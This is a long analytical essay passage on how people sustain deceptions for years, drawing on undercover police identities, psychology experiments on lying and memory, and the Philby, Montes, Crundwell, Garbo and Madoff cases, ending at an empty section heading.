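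Clark's story was close to the truth about someone else. The real boy's birthplace and relatives were no easier for Clark to remember than invented details, because he had to learn them the same way. They did give him a genuine certificate, but the boy's records continued past the point where Clark needed them to stop, and anyone who doubted him could find the later ones.

Coles knew of the weakness and described some ways around it. One was to use the birth details of an adopted child who had died under the adoptive family's name, so that a search under the birth name would find no death. By June 1995 the unit had stopped taking names from the death register. Its managers feared that computerized records would make the practice easier to expose, and they had learned that officers could get their other documents without a birth certificate. They also reasoned that activists who uncovered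 a dead child's identity would suspect a professional spy, when they might otherwise suspect only an ordinary informer.

So the police began inventing identities entirely, which seems to have been the right choice. A fictitious man has no death certificate for activists to find. He has no birth certificate either, but activists who can't find one may simply have searched badly. By 2013, Operation Herne, a police investigation, had counted 106 cover identities used over the unit's forty years. It classed 42 as certainly or very probably taken from dead children and 45 as fictitious, and had not yet resolved the rest. The Week's *A public inquiry is laying bare decades' worth of dubious tactics* gives a later figure of about 80 dead children's identities used by undercover officers.

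The officers' real lives also caused trouble. The Undercover Policing Inquiry found that in February 1973 a woman at a political meeting recognized an undercover officer and knew he was a policeman. His managers immediately withdrew him and two colleagues. Another officer's girlfriend showed her holiday photographs at work, and a workmate recognized "the policeman" as a fellow activist. Both officers remembered their cover stories, but they were living under two names in the same city, so anyone who met them under both could expose them. Rocha never faced this danger, because his colleagues, relatives and neighbors all knew him by the same name.

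Officers who went back to their own names still had things to conceal, but they needed a much simpler story. An officer known as HN60 worked undercover as "Dave Evans" from 1998 to 2005. According to The Justice Gap's *The uncertain future of the Spycops inquiry*, he lied to Operation Herne in 2013 and to the public inquiry in 2022 by denying any sexual relationships during his deployment. By then he no longer had to remember a false childhood and only had to repeat one denial. The denial held until a member of the public watched another witness give evidence in 2024 and came forward with information about a woman HN60 had deceived. He admitted the relationship in July 2026.

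## What experiments show about remembering lies

An officer who repeats one denial seems to have an easier job than one who has to invent a childhood, but cases can't show how much mental work either does. Psychologists have tried to measure this work in the laboratory, mostly expecting to find a lot of it. Robert Feldman, for example, said in Inside Science's *Lies Take The Lead In 'Graceland'* (2013) that a double identity takes constant thought and "an excellent memory". The experiments partly support his claim about effort. They are less informative about memory, because most give the liar almost nothing to remember.

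On the standard account, a liar has to hold back the truth, build a plausible alternative and remember it afterwards, none of which an honest person has to do. Jeffrey Walczyk and colleagues divide lying into four steps, summarized in *Lying Takes Time* (Suchotzki, Verschuere and colleagues, 2017). A question first *activates* the true answer in the liar's long-term memory. The liar then *decides* whether and how to change it, *constructs* the lie, and *acts* it out. Each step can add to the liar's cognitive load, the mental work a task demands.

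Walczyk's theory also predicts that lying gets harder the more firmly the true answer is established, and easier the more the liar has rehearsed the false one. By the tenth year of a deception, the liar has long since decided to lie and worked out most of the answers, so the remaining work would be holding back the truth and acting the part. If the theory is right, experiments on fresh lies probably overstate the effort an old lie takes.

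### How much slower people are when they lie

A typical experiment uses the Sheffield lie test. A participant first gives honest answers to simple questions, such as whether they drank water that day. The same questions then appear on a screen in random order, and the participant presses a key for yes or no. They must tell the truth if the answer labels are blue and lie if they are yellow (or the other way round). The experimenter compares how long the honest answers and the lies take.

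Suchotzki and colleagues pooled 114 studies of this general kind, with 3,307 participants. After they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results, the standardized difference in response time between lies and truths was 1.05 (95 percent confidence interval 0.93 to 1.17). Psychologists usually call anything above 0.8 large. None of the studies found that people were significantly faster when lying.

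In *Inhibition and cognitive workload during deception about planned behavior* (Scheuble-Cabrera, Voltz and Beauducel, 2026), 114 people lied and told the truth about their own plans, such as whether they wanted children. True answers took 0.83 seconds on average and lies took 1.10, a difference of only 0.27 seconds.

It's doubtful that anyone would notice this in conversation. Two earlier meta-analyses of liars in interviews found differences of only 0.02 and 0.13, neither significant. Suchotzki and colleagues blame poor measurement, since the interviewers often used stopwatches and recorded few answers from each person. That may well be right, but a spy's colleagues don't time answers at all. Mapala, Warmelink and Linkenauger (2017) found that liars answered the critical questions *faster* than the others, and they doubt that the usual result holds outside the laboratory.

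People can also hide the delay. Suchotzki and colleagues separately pooled another 17 studies in which participants learned how the test worked or how to beat it, for instance by slowing their truthful answers. In those studies the difference fell to 0.13, which could easily be due to chance.

A more basic problem is that the standard task leaves out most of what a person has to do to keep up a deception for years. The experimenter tells participants when to lie, so they don't have to decide. Inventing the lie is trivial because it is just the opposite of the truth, and nobody has to remember what they told someone months earlier. *Psychopathic Traits and Their Relationship with the Cognitive Costs and Compulsive Nature*, which reports such a test on criminal offenders, adds that nobody has to act sincere in front of a computer. The offenders were also much slower when lying and made nearly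 twice as many errors. Since the task demands so little else, the delay probably comes mainly from holding back the true answer.

Lying led to more errors as well as delay, but the laboratory error rate probably overstates the danger to a spy. In the study by Scheuble-Cabrera and colleagues, participants got about 9 percent of answers wrong when they were supposed to lie, compared with 4 percent when they were supposed to tell the truth. A spy who works 250 days a year has to keep the risk of a fatal slip down to about one in 7,200 per working day to have even odds of lasting twenty years. But the participants were pressing buttons through hundreds of trials with nothing at stake. A spy can pause, and a slip of the tongue is rarely fatal if he corrects it.

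Aldert Vrij and others have tried to use the extra mental work of lying to detect it. *A cognitive approach to lie detection* (Vrij, Fisher and Blank, 2017) describes three techniques: giving the interviewee a second task during the interview, encouraging them to say more, and asking unexpected questions. The second task is expected to hurt liars more than honest people because liars are already busy.

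*Taxing the Brain to Uncover Lying?*, by Verschuere, Köbis and colleagues, pooled 21 studies, 11 of them unpublished, with 792 participants in total. People responded more slowly when lying than when telling the truth, but giving them extra mental work apparently did not widen the gap. It should have widened if lying about simple facts used up most of a person's mental capacity. This suggests that such lies leave a fair amount of capacity free, at least when the liar only has to answer yes or no.

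### Whether practice makes lying easier

In *Learning to Lie* (2012), Van Bockstaele, Verschuere and colleagues gave 42 students a long version of the Sheffield test. The middle part consisted of 540 training trials, in which one group lied on 75 percent of the questions, another on 50 percent and a third on 25 percent. Before and after training, all three groups lied on half the questions.

While the training lasted, lying became easier for the students who did it most. On questions that all three groups treated alike, the extra time these students needed for a lie fell from 222 to 53 milliseconds. It rose from 163 to 239 for those who mostly told the truth. Afterwards the groups differed only on the particular questions used for the training:

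| Share of lies in training | Trained questions, before | Trained questions, after | Other questions, before | Other questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 111 ms | 24 ms | 222 ms | 180 ms |
| 50% | 226 ms | 131 ms | 148 ms | 171 ms |
| 25% | 189 ms | 269 ms | 163 ms | 127 ms |

Van Bockstaele and colleagues conclude that a little practice changes how much longer it takes to lie than to tell the truth, but only for the lies a person has practiced. The group in the middle row lied half the time on both sets of questions, so the extra time should have changed equally on both. Instead it fell by 95 milliseconds on one set and rose by 23 on the other. With 14 students in each group, shifts of that size can evidently be noise, so the 87-millisecond improvement in the top row could be noise too. The difference between groups after training is better evidence. The extra time was 24 milliseconds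 for students who had mostly lied about the trained questions and 269 for those who had mostly told the truth about them.

Hu, Chen and Fu (2012), in *A Repeated Lie Becomes a Truth?*, ran an experiment closer to living under a false name. Their 48 participants had to deny their own name, birth date and hometown and claim somebody else's. A third then did an unrelated task, a third were told to lie faster, and a third were told the same and also practiced for 360 trials. Given the task's design, about 270 of those trials required a false answer, or 45 for each piece of information.

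The gap between lies and truths did not change in the first group. It fell from 112 to 63 milliseconds in the group that only received the instruction, and from 109 to 16 milliseconds in the group that practiced. With 16 people, that last gap was too small to distinguish from zero. The second test came straight after the practice, so the experiment can't show whether the benefit would have lasted a week.

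In a later paper, *Assessing the impact of previous experience on lie effects*, Mazzuca, Benassi and colleagues (2021) describe the evidence on practice as conflicting. They trained some participants on a task with no lies in it. Participants pressed the left key for something on the right and the right key for something on the left, on the theory that this, like lying, exercises the ability to override an automatic response. After training, the extra time they took to lie rather than tell the truth fell from 584 to 392 milliseconds. It also fell from 539 to 418 in people who had no training, though that drop was not statistically significant. Taking the test twice may account for a good part of the improvement.

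The study by Scheuble-Cabrera and colleagues is the largest and most recent of these experiments, and its participants repeated the whole task. In the second round, their lies were 125 milliseconds faster and their true answers 45 milliseconds faster, so the gap between them shrank from 317 to 238 milliseconds. The gap in errors also shrank. Scheuble-Cabrera and colleagues stress that the difference in response times was larger relative to its standard error in the second round. That means the difference had become more uniform across people, which can happen even as it shrinks. However, an electrical brain signal that researchers associate with conflict between two responses was stronger for lies, and repetition did not significantly change this difference.

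Repeating a particular lie probably makes it quicker to tell, perhaps almost as quick as the truth. There is little evidence that practice makes someone better at lying in general, but a long-term deceiver may not need that, because people keep asking about the same few things, such as where he comes from and what he does for a living. Andy Coles advised undercover officers to use their new name and date of birth at every opportunity, which is the kind of practice that seems to help in the experiments.

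### Prepared answers and unexpected questions

Around 2000, the Swedish psychologists Pär Anders Granhag and Leif Strömwall studied repeated interrogations and found that liars were about as consistent as people telling the truth, and sometimes more so. The common belief that liars contradict themselves and honest people don't is therefore often wrong.

They called their explanation the "repeat versus reconstruct" hypothesis. Someone who really had dinner with a friend rebuilds the evening from memory each time she describes it. On Monday she mentions the slow waiter, and on Friday she forgets him but recalls that it rained. Someone who invented the dinner has no memory of it to draw on, so he repeats the account he prepared. The honest diner's reports therefore vary with what she recalls each time, while the liar's stay the same for as long as he remembers what he prepared.

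This makes a long deception look more manageable. The liar has to remember a script of perhaps a few dozen sentences, and honest people are not very consistent themselves, so he doesn't have to be either. But according to the editorial *The impact of internal and external influences on memory* (2024), Dianiska and Meissner found that lying made people less consistent from one interview to the next and less accurate about the original event. Differences in preparation may partly explain the conflicting results, since a liar without a script must try to recall what he improvised.

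Many liars also reconstruct parts of their story from real memories. A man who went to the gym on Thursday but says he went on Tuesday can recall the real visit each time he tells the story, so his accounts vary as naturally as an honest person's.

In a 2009 experiment, Vrij and colleagues asked liars questions they were unlikely to have prepared for. Pairs of people said they had eaten lunch together in a restaurant, which was true of some pairs and a lie for the others. An interviewer questioned the members of each pair separately, starting with questions that liars would expect, such as what they had done there. He then asked about the layout of the room and the order of events, and had each person draw the restaurant.

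The liars' accounts matched each other about as well as the honest ones on the expected questions, but less well on the unexpected ones, because each liar had to make up the answer alone. *The effect of statement type and repetition on deception detection* reports that the method could classify 80 percent of liars and truth tellers correctly, where guessing would give 50. The drawings worked particularly well, because two honest diners draw the door in the same place without having discussed it.

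A spy who works alone has no partner to contradict, but he has the same difficulty with facts that follow from his story. Mazzuca and colleagues cite work by Monaro and others, who tracked people's mouse movements as they answered questions on a computer. Unexpected questions made liars move the mouse more erratically and make more errors. A well-known example of such a question is what the person's star sign is. Someone born on May 3 has known for years that she is a Taurus, but a man who has just memorized that date as his birthday has to work it out.

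Time probably helps with these questions. After a year of using a false birthday, a man will have been asked his star sign, and he will have an answer ready the next time. Each such question leaves one fewer to surprise him later, but he also has to remember the answer he improvised, because somebody heard it. Whether he remembers it depends partly on what kind of lie it was.

### What lying does to the liar's memory

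People remember false descriptions better than false denials. In *The truth about lying* (Vieira, 2012), participants saw pictures of objects, then described some objects and denied having seen others, sometimes truthfully and sometimes not. Two days later, they remembered well that they had described objects they never saw, but they often forgot having denied seeing objects they had seen.

Otgaar and Baker (2018), in *When lying changes memory for the truth*, built a general account of how denial and fabrication affect memory differently. As *The impact of lying about a traumatic virtual reality experience on memory* explains it, people who deny something do not rehearse it, so their memory of it weakens. People who fabricate create new details, which they may later mistake for memories of the event.

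A denial can be hard to keep up, even though the word "no" contains no details, because it rules out many later remarks. Suppose a spy tells a neighbor that he has never been to Vienna. If he forgets having said so, he may mention a café there two years later, and the neighbor may remember the denial. Small denials made on the spur of the moment are the riskiest. The spy is unlikely to forget that he denies being a spy, and he could work out the right answer even if he did.

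People who deny something mainly forget the conversation about it. *Research on the Effects of Lying on Memory* (2022) calls this denial-induced forgetting and describes it as a recurrent finding. People who denied details of a video were less likely to remember having discussed those details, but they usually still remembered the video itself. A few studies found that memory of the video suffered too, apparently when the denial involved strong emotion or a lot of effort.

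Denying one's own actions seems to damage memory of the truth even less. *Tracing memory suppression and transformation* (2026), a review, describes an experiment in which participants performed some actions and only imagined others. Repeatedly denying a performed action did not simply erase the memory of it. But when participants repeatedly claimed to have performed an action they had only imagined, 16 of 30 later reported that they really had. The review warns against assuming that a guilty suspect who denies an act long enough will forget it. It also notes that researchers have not settled why denial weakens memory.

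Telling a made-up story can change belief as well. In Danielle Polage's *The Effect of Telling Lies on Belief in the Truth*, people rated how sure they were that various events had happened to them, lied about some of these events, and rated them again. Belief rose by 1.27 points for events they had lied about and by 0.62 for events they had not. It rose most, by 1.51, when they had both prepared and told the lie, but it also rose by 0.44 when they had done neither, so lying explains only part of the change.

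The largest body of evidence on invented details comes from studies of forced confabulation, where people must answer questions that have no answer. For instance, participants watch a film clip and then have to say what logo was on a man's shirt when there was no logo. Some later remember seeing what they made up. In their meta-analysis *Factors affecting the forced confabulation effect*, Riesthuis, Otgaar and colleagues (2023) confirmed this effect and examined what strengthens it.

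Three of their results bear on long deception. People were more likely to form false memories of details they had invented voluntarily than of details they had been forced to supply. The effect appeared stronger when an interviewer confirmed the invention. Invented details could turn into memories fairly quickly, but whole invented events took longer. In one study that Riesthuis and colleagues describe, there was no robust effect after one week, but after eight weeks participants misremembered an entire prank that had never happened.

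A long-term deceiver meets all three conditions, because he makes up his own story, his friends affirm it, and years pass. But participants in these studies were guessing about a film and may have thought their guesses were right, whereas a deceiver knows his story is false. Riesthuis and colleagues also caution that the question itself may mislead people, because asking about a logo implies that there was one. In addition, the effect appeared mainly in studies that compared participants with themselves rather than with other people.

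If a false story does start to feel like a memory, the deceiver no longer has to hold back a competing truth, and he can reconstruct the story as honest people do. But he may forget which parts nobody can confirm. Ruth, the hospital buyer whose brother is a supplier, is safer if she remembers that she made up the trade fair in Leeds. Otherwise she might suggest that an auditor who doubts her look up the list of exhibitors.

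No experiment has followed liars for years, so applying these findings to long deceptions is extrapolation. Hu and colleagues tested people within a single session, and Vieira waited two days. In one of the longer studies of repeated lying, *The effects of repeated denials and fabrication on memory*, Battista, Mangiulli and colleagues had 121 people lie or tell the truth about a filmed burglary, once about some details and four times about others, over about ten days. Even the eight-week delay is less than 1% of a twenty-year deception. Practice effects could level off after a month, and a false memory could fade as real ones do. Researchers could learn more by interviewing former undercover officers about facts in their old files, although these officers would not be a random sample.

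### Thinking about a secret when nobody asks

The experiments above all measure what happens when someone questions a liar. Michael Slepian, a psychologist at Columbia University, has instead studied how people live with secrets from day to day. In a series of studies he published with Jinseok Chun and Malia Mason in 2017, people reported how often they had hidden a secret in conversation and how often it had simply come to mind.

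People's minds wandered to their secrets far more often than they had to conceal them. The more often they thought about a secret, the unhappier they tended to be, but how often they hid it did not predict unhappiness. These are people's own estimates, mostly about private matters such as affairs and money, and unhappy people may just brood more. But the pattern fits the accounts of undercover agents who found loneliness harder than remembering their cover stories.

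Thinking about a secret often might make the deception easier to keep up. If people forget facts they have denied because they don't rehearse them, they should remember a secret they think about every evening, and they can also use that time to prepare for questions. But this rehearsal probably helps them remember the central secret more than the small lies that protect it. A man who thinks about his affair every night may never go over which film he told his wife he had seen.

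## How routine replaces decisions

Rehearsed answers help with questions, but a deceiver also has to act, often every working day. A spy has to obtain documents and pass them on, and an embezzler has to move money and keep certain letters from colleagues. The British intelligence officer Kim Philby, the American defense analyst Ana Montes and the city treasurer Rita Crundwell all deceived their employers for more than fifteen years. All three made much of this work routine, repeating the same sequence of actions with few new decisions.

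A routine leaves a deceiver fewer decisions to get wrong. Suppose taking a file out of an office involves choosing the file, bag, exit and time, and each new choice carries a one-in-10,000 chance of a fatal error. Someone who makes all four choices on 250 evenings a year has about a 10 percent chance of a fatal error each year. If he chooses the bag, exit and time once and keeps to them, the chance falls to about 2.5 percent. This assumes he chose them well, because a badly chosen exit is a danger every evening.

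A routine can also make unusual conduct look ordinary. A man who first takes a bulging briefcase home in his fifth year at a job may attract a remark, but if he has done it since his first week, his colleagues probably consider it normal for him.

### Routine, habit and planning

*Our actions are dictated by “autopilot”, not choice, finds new study* (University of Surrey, 2025) defines a habit as an action that an everyday setting prompts automatically, because the person has learned to associate the two. A routine may include habits, but a person can also follow a routine deliberately. Planning means working out what to do when no existing routine covers the situation.

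Ruth, the hospital buyer whose brother owns a supplier, was planning when she first worked out how to satisfy the auditors. Forging two quotations before each year's audit is a routine. It has become a habit if she now reaches for the rival firms' letterhead without thinking when the auditors' letter arrives. She then relies less on prospective memory, because she doesn't have to keep the task in mind until the letter comes, but the habit won't help in a year when the auditors arrive unannounced.

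For *How habitual is everyday life?*, Rebar, Vincent and colleagues (2025) messaged 105 people in the UK and Australia at six random times a day for a week, according to BBC Science Focus' *Your brain runs on autopilot most of the time*. They asked what each person was doing and whether it was habitual, intentional or both. Habit set off about two-thirds of the actions. Most of these were also intended (46 percent of all actions), but about a fifth of all actions were habits that did not match the person's intentions.

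These percentages come from people's own judgments about behavior they may barely have noticed, so the exact figures are uncertain. But if habit is anywhere near this common, spies caught in their first month presumably had routines too, so the three cases below are only weak evidence that routine makes a deception last.

Habits typically form when someone repeats an act they intended, according to CQUniversity's *Habit drives most daily actions, research reveals*, so a deceiver can probably acquire useful ones on purpose. But he also keeps his old habits. A man who has signed his real name for thirty years may sign it again when a clerk hands him a form. Andy Coles's advice to practice a new signature guards against this.

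### Philby's briefcase

Soviet intelligence recruited Philby several years before he joined MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, during the Second World War. In 1981 he gave a secret lecture about his career to officers of the Stasi, the East German intelligence service. The BBC found a videotape of the lecture in the Stasi archives and published extracts in 2016.

In the BBC's *Kim Philby, British double agent, reveals all in secret video*, Philby said he left the office every evening with a briefcase full of his own reports and files from the archive. He handed them to his Soviet contact, the Soviets photographed them, and early the next morning he collected them and put them back. He said he did this "regularly year in year out".

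If Philby's account is accurate, he usually returned the files before anyone was likely to want them, so he rarely needed a story about where they were. He also went drinking two or three times a week with the archivist who managed them, and could get files that had nothing to do with his job. A stranger asking for those files might have had to give a reason, but the archivist was probably used to doing Philby favors.

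Other parts of Philby's career required planning that no routine could replace. He spent years working his way toward MI6 through journalism and well-placed friends. Later, on Soviet instructions, he schemed to remove his chief, Felix Cowgill, and take his job.

His closing advice to the Stasi was that agents should never confess, even when an interrogator shows them a document in their own handwriting. An agent may be interrogated only once, so this is a rule rather than a routine, but it also saves decisions. An agent who has already decided to deny everything doesn't have to work out which admissions are safe while tired and frightened.

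Philby was entertaining admirers with stories about events decades earlier, and "every evening" is hard to take literally, because a Soviet officer would have had to meet him every night for years. He also said he survived because the British upper class could not believe that one of its own was a traitor, and because many people in MI6 had a lot to lose if he was one. He admitted that proper discipline in handling papers would have made his thefts "quite impossible".

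Guards would not have needed much discipline to make a search likely. If they had searched one bag in 500 at random, someone who carried secret files out on 250 evenings a year would have had a 39 percent chance of being searched within the first year and a 92 percent chance within five years.

### Montes's memory

Montes worked in a building where guards did search bags. Cuban intelligence recruited her in 1984, and the next year she joined the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which analyzes foreign armed forces for the Pentagon. She spied for Cuba until the FBI arrested her in September 2001. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate the Espionage* (2005) found that the random inspections reinforced her early decision never to take classified material out of the building. She memorized it instead and typed up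 what she remembered on her laptop at home, according to CNN (2016), which drew on the FBI's account.

This took a good memory, but she had to remember each day's material only until she typed it up a few hours later. Her work as an analyst consisted largely of reading reports and extracting what mattered, so she got plenty of practice.

She also followed strict rules about what to read and say. She believed DIA could trace what its employees looked up, so she searched only for subjects she could explain as part of her job. She told the Cubans she would not seek information outside her own area. At work she tried not to say or write anything she could not support with available intelligence. With these rules, she did not have to judge each day how far she could go, and much of her spying was identical to her job. From 1993 her job was to cover Cuba, so nobody had reason to wonder why she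 spent all day reading about it.

Between early 1986 and late 1998 Montes met her Cuban handlers in the Washington area every two or three weeks, usually at a restaurant on a weekend, for a total of roughly 220 to 340 meetings. Her reputation probably helped to hide them, because people who expected her to keep to herself were unlikely to ask about her weekends. She lived alone, seldom left her desk, avoided office parties and cultivated an aloof manner. Her coworkers nicknamed her "la otra", Spanish for "the other" or "the outsider".

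According to the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General, the first years were the hardest for her, because she had to learn to blend in and stop voicing the political opinions she had shared freely as a student. By the 1990s she was presumably used to it.

A break in her routine did attract suspicion once. On February 24, 1996, Cuba shot down two small planes flown by Brothers to the Rescue, a Cuban exile group. DIA called Montes in the next day, a Sunday, and she joined a task force at the Pentagon. A coworker later reported secondhand that she had received a phone call, become visibly agitated and left at 8 p.m., when she should have stayed until 10. Montes said she was exhausted and had left sometime between 8 and 10.

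Her leaving work at eight on a Sunday evening may have looked strange only because she was known for staying at her desk. In April the coworker reported her to DIA. He also had other concerns, including her opposition to US policy on Cuba. An investigator interviewed her that November but could not substantiate the allegations, and she kept her access to secrets for almost five more years.

### Crundwell's mail

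Rita Crundwell became comptroller of Dixon, Illinois, a city of about 16,000 people, in 1983. In December 1990 she opened a secret bank account in the city's name. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Dixon Comptroller Rita Crundwell Sentenced To Nearly 20 Years*, she stole $53.7 million from the city over two decades, while earning a salary that had reached $80,000 by the end. She spent much of the money on breeding quarter horses.

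She moved the money in much the same way each time. She transferred it from other city accounts into one called the Capital Development Fund, wrote a check from that fund to "Treasurer", and deposited the check in the secret account. One day in September 2009, she moved $350,000 this way, made a false invoice for the auditors, and used $225,000 to cover a check she had already written for a horse named Pizzazzy Lady.

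She followed the same steps as the sums grew. She took about $181,000 in 1991 and $5.8 million in 2008, 32 times as much, but the average rise was only about 23 percent a year, so one year's budget gap may not have looked very different from the last. Her regular explanation for the gaps was that the economy was weak and the state was late with its payments.

Crundwell collected the city's mail herself so that her colleagues wouldn't see the secret account's statements. After ten or twenty years, this presumably looked like one of her duties. But she was also away for her horse business about four months a year, according to Shaw Local (2012). During those absences, a relative or another employee picked up the mail and set hers aside.

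The city clerk, Kathe Swanson, stood in for Crundwell in the autumn of 2011 and needed bank statements for the monthly treasurer's report. The University of New Mexico's *Dixon Fraud* explains that Swanson was used to Crundwell telling her which accounts to ask for. This time she was in a hurry and asked the bank for all of them. One statement was for an account she had never heard of. She showed it to the mayor, Jim Burke, who didn't recognize the account either and went to the FBI. Burke and Swanson then kept the discovery secret at work for about six months, according to Shaw Local's *Dixon mayor, clerk endured 6 months of silence* (2012).

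Crundwell had been away many times before without being exposed. Even at four weeks a year, her absences would add up to more than 80 weeks over the course of the fraud. She was exposed in 2011 because her arrangement for being away failed. She could ask people to set aside her mail and order particular statements, but she could not explain why, as an honest treasurer could in notes to her deputy. Swanson therefore had no way of knowing that a small shortcut would matter.

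### Compulsory leave and job rotation

Some employers try to exploit this weakness through a set period of compulsory leave, during which somebody else does the employee's work, or through job rotation, in which employees swap posts from time to time. American bank regulators have recommended since the 1990s that people in sensitive positions be away for at least two consecutive weeks each year.

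The evidence that these policies shorten frauds is mostly indirect. ACFE reports that anti-fraud controls in general are associated with smaller losses and faster detection. It singles out surprise audits, management review and proactive data monitoring, with reductions of between 44 and 55 percent. Like compulsory leave, these controls have someone other than the fraudster look at the work. But organizations that use them probably also keep better books and hire more careful managers, so we can't tell how much of the difference is due to the controls, let alone how much difference compulsory leave would make.

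The Dixon case is a reason to doubt that leave alone does much to expose fraud. Crundwell was away for sixteen weeks in 2011, far longer than the regulators' two weeks, and in earlier years her stand-ins had followed her instructions and found nothing. Leave is more likely to expose a fraud if the replacement does the whole job and gets the records directly from the bank. Timing also matters, because a monthly statement has slightly less than an even chance of arriving during a two-week absence.

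Job rotation is harder to wait out than a fortnight's leave, because the fraudster does not get the old post back. After the theft, Dixon split its finance work among several clerks and an accounting technician. According to Shaw Local (2014), most of them had already worked for the city but took on different duties, and no employee can now complete any process alone. A large employer could measure the effect of leave separately by introducing it in some branches a few years before others and comparing how long frauds lasted in each. The branches would need to be similar and to have enough frauds to compare.

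### When the pattern gives someone away

A routine may protect a deceiver from people who notice only what is unusual, but it can help anyone who finds one instance and looks for more. Crundwell kept the same secret account for more than twenty years. The U.S. Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Rita A. Crundwell*, traces it from First Bank South through three successor banks. The last was Fifth Third, where the city also kept its Capital Development Fund, so Swanson's request to that bank brought up both accounts. Statements from the secret account could then show investigators where the money had gone.

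Organizations can also keep repeating a method. British undercover police kept using dead children's names after activists had found the death certificate for "Rick Gibson", one officer's alias, so activists could try the same search on anyone else they suspected.

Cuba's intelligence service has long sent encrypted messages to agents abroad by broadcasting numbers over shortwave radio. *Cuban Agent Communications* (Rijmenants, 2010) notes that people consider the method secure, yet it has supplied hard physical evidence in cases that ended in convictions. Montes's shortwave radio and laptop were both part of the FBI's case against her. But the FBI already suspected her when it gathered this evidence, so the radio routine helped to prove her guilt but did not expose her.

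A habit helped the FBI identify Robert Hanssen. In 2000 the bureau bought material from a Russian source about an unidentified spy. Investigators expected it to incriminate a CIA officer, but they recognized Hanssen's voice on a tape and, in the spy's letters, a crude General Patton phrase that he liked to quote. Hanssen had taken care never to tell the Russians his name, but he probably never considered that his favorite quotations could identify him.

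## How external records carry the story

A deceiver with a good routine knows what to do next, but he may still forget what he told an auditor three years ago. If he kept a letter, a ledger or a computer file, he can look it up. In the largest known deceptions, nobody could have remembered the whole story, but the deceivers could rely on records instead.

Most fraudsters falsify records of some kind. False physical documents appeared in 39 percent of ACFE's cases and false electronic ones in 28 percent, and a single case can count toward both figures. The fraudster did nothing to conceal the fraud in only 11 percent of cases. But a clerk who forged one receipt counts as much in these statistics as a firm that printed false statements for thirty years. A wartime spy's letters and Bernard Madoff's computers better illustrate how much records can help sustain a deception.

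### Garbo's imaginary agents

Juan Pujol, whom MI5 code-named Garbo, was a Spaniard who wanted to work against Nazi Germany. British officials turned him down, so in 1941 he persuaded German intelligence to send him to Britain as a spy. He went to Lisbon instead and wrote his reports there using a guidebook, a map and a railway timetable. He had never been to Britain, so he made mistakes, such as telling the Germans that men in Glasgow would do anything for a liter of wine.

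MI5 brought Pujol to London in April 1942 and gave him a Spanish-speaking case officer, Tomás Harris. Together they built up a network of 27 invented sub-agents, who lived all over the country and had their own jobs and opinions. Pujol passed on their reports by radio and in letters, writing in secret ink between the lines of an ordinary message. He wrote 315 letters, averaging about 2,000 words each.

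MI5 kept copies and files, so Harris and Pujol didn't have to remember all that invented material, which probably no one could have done reliably. Before writing as a sub-agent, they could check where he lived and what he had last reported. Decoded German messages also showed Harris which parts of the story had reached Berlin, so he had some of the Germans' record as well as his own.

Sometimes MI5 had to create a record for the Germans to see. One sub-agent supposedly lived in Liverpool, where he could hardly have missed the ships gathering in 1942 for the Allied invasion of North Africa. Pujol reported that the man had fallen ill, and later that he had died. MI5 placed a death notice in a local newspaper, Pujol sent it to the Germans, and they agreed to support the widow.

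Garbo's story could also survive some errors. Real informants disagree and get things wrong, so a contradiction between two of his sub-agents did not expose either of them, and he could blame a false report on whoever had supposedly sent it. The Germans could not search MI5's offices, so Harris could safely write everything down. Madoff's clients, by contrast, expected their accounts to be right to the cent, and regulators could visit the office where he kept his records.

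### Who wrote Madoff's records

Madoff's New York firm had a genuine business trading shares. It also had an investment advisory business, which took clients' money and claimed to invest it. According to the *Indictment* (2013) of five employees in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, the advisory business almost never made trades. When the firm collapsed in December 2008, its more than 4,000 advisory accounts supposedly held about $65 billion, but the firm had about $300 million in assets.

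Madoff pleaded guilty to eleven charges in March 2009. *Information* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, 2009), the charging document against Frank DiPascali, lists them. DiPascali, who managed most of the advisory accounts, also pleaded guilty and testified against five colleagues. Annette Bongiorno made up trades for Madoff's oldest clients, and Joann Crupi helped DiPascali with the other accounts. Daniel Bonventre kept the general ledger, the firm's main accounting record. Jerome O'Hara and George Perez wrote the programs. DiPascali at first gave the two programmers a false reason for some of their work, but a jury convicted all five colleagues in 2014.

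Most of the detail comes from prosecutors and from DiPascali, who had good reason to please them and whom several defendants accused of lying. But the jury could compare his account of the records with the records themselves. In the trial transcript from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2013), he describes how Bongiorno helped to backdate loans from a client, Norman Levy, to his two children. Bongiorno's handwritten notes set out nearly the same steps. In February 1996 Madoff told her to open new accounts dated January 1995 and to show $200 million going to each child. (DiPascali may have seen the notes before he testified, but Bongiorno still wrote them.)

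### How an old price became a trade

Madoff's staff chose their invented trades after they knew the prices, so they didn't have to announce a trade in advance and hope that prices would move the right way. In the early years they worked from newspapers and index cards. By the 2000s DiPascali was looking up past prices on Bloomberg, a financial data service.

From the early 1990s, Madoff told most clients that he bought a basket of 35 to 50 large American stocks and used options to limit the losses. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Indictment* (2010) of O'Hara and Perez describes how the firm faked these trades. Madoff told DiPascali what gain or loss he wanted to report. DiPascali and his staff then put together baskets on paper and tracked how they would have performed. When Madoff decided to "enter the market", they typed the chosen basket into a computer,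 sometimes at prices from a day or more earlier. A program gave each client a share in proportion to his supposed balance, and the firm printed tens of thousands of slips confirming the purchases. Later the staff "sold" the stocks with the same hindsight and "bought" Treasury bills, short-term loans to the US government.

They tried to keep every price within the range at which the stock had traded that day, so a client who checked a newspaper would find nothing wrong. This follows Masterman's advice about building a lie on truth. The companies, prices and dividends were real, and only the purchase was false.

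Choosing trades in hindsight could also make them look too good. DiPascali testified that Madoff banned "story stocks", whose prices had jumped because of news such as a takeover. If a client appeared to have bought one just before the announcement, a regulator might suspect insider trading. The firm could not have cleared the client without admitting that it had made up the trade.

Bongiorno deliberately included losing trades. *Sentencing Submission on Behalf of the United States of America*, by the prosecutors Bharara, Schwartz and colleagues, quotes a note in which she planned $125 million of trades for one set of accounts, with eight winners, three losers and a net gain of $51 million.

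Madoff also needed a record of his promises. He had promised some clients almost exactly 17 percent a year, plus a fixed sum for bringing in other investors. Each year for 14 or 15 years, between Christmas and New Year, DiPascali worked out how far each account had fallen short and made up the difference with invented option trades. He kept a sheet for each year in a folder in his desk, with columns for the account number, the amount needed and the reason.

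### The computer that checked nothing

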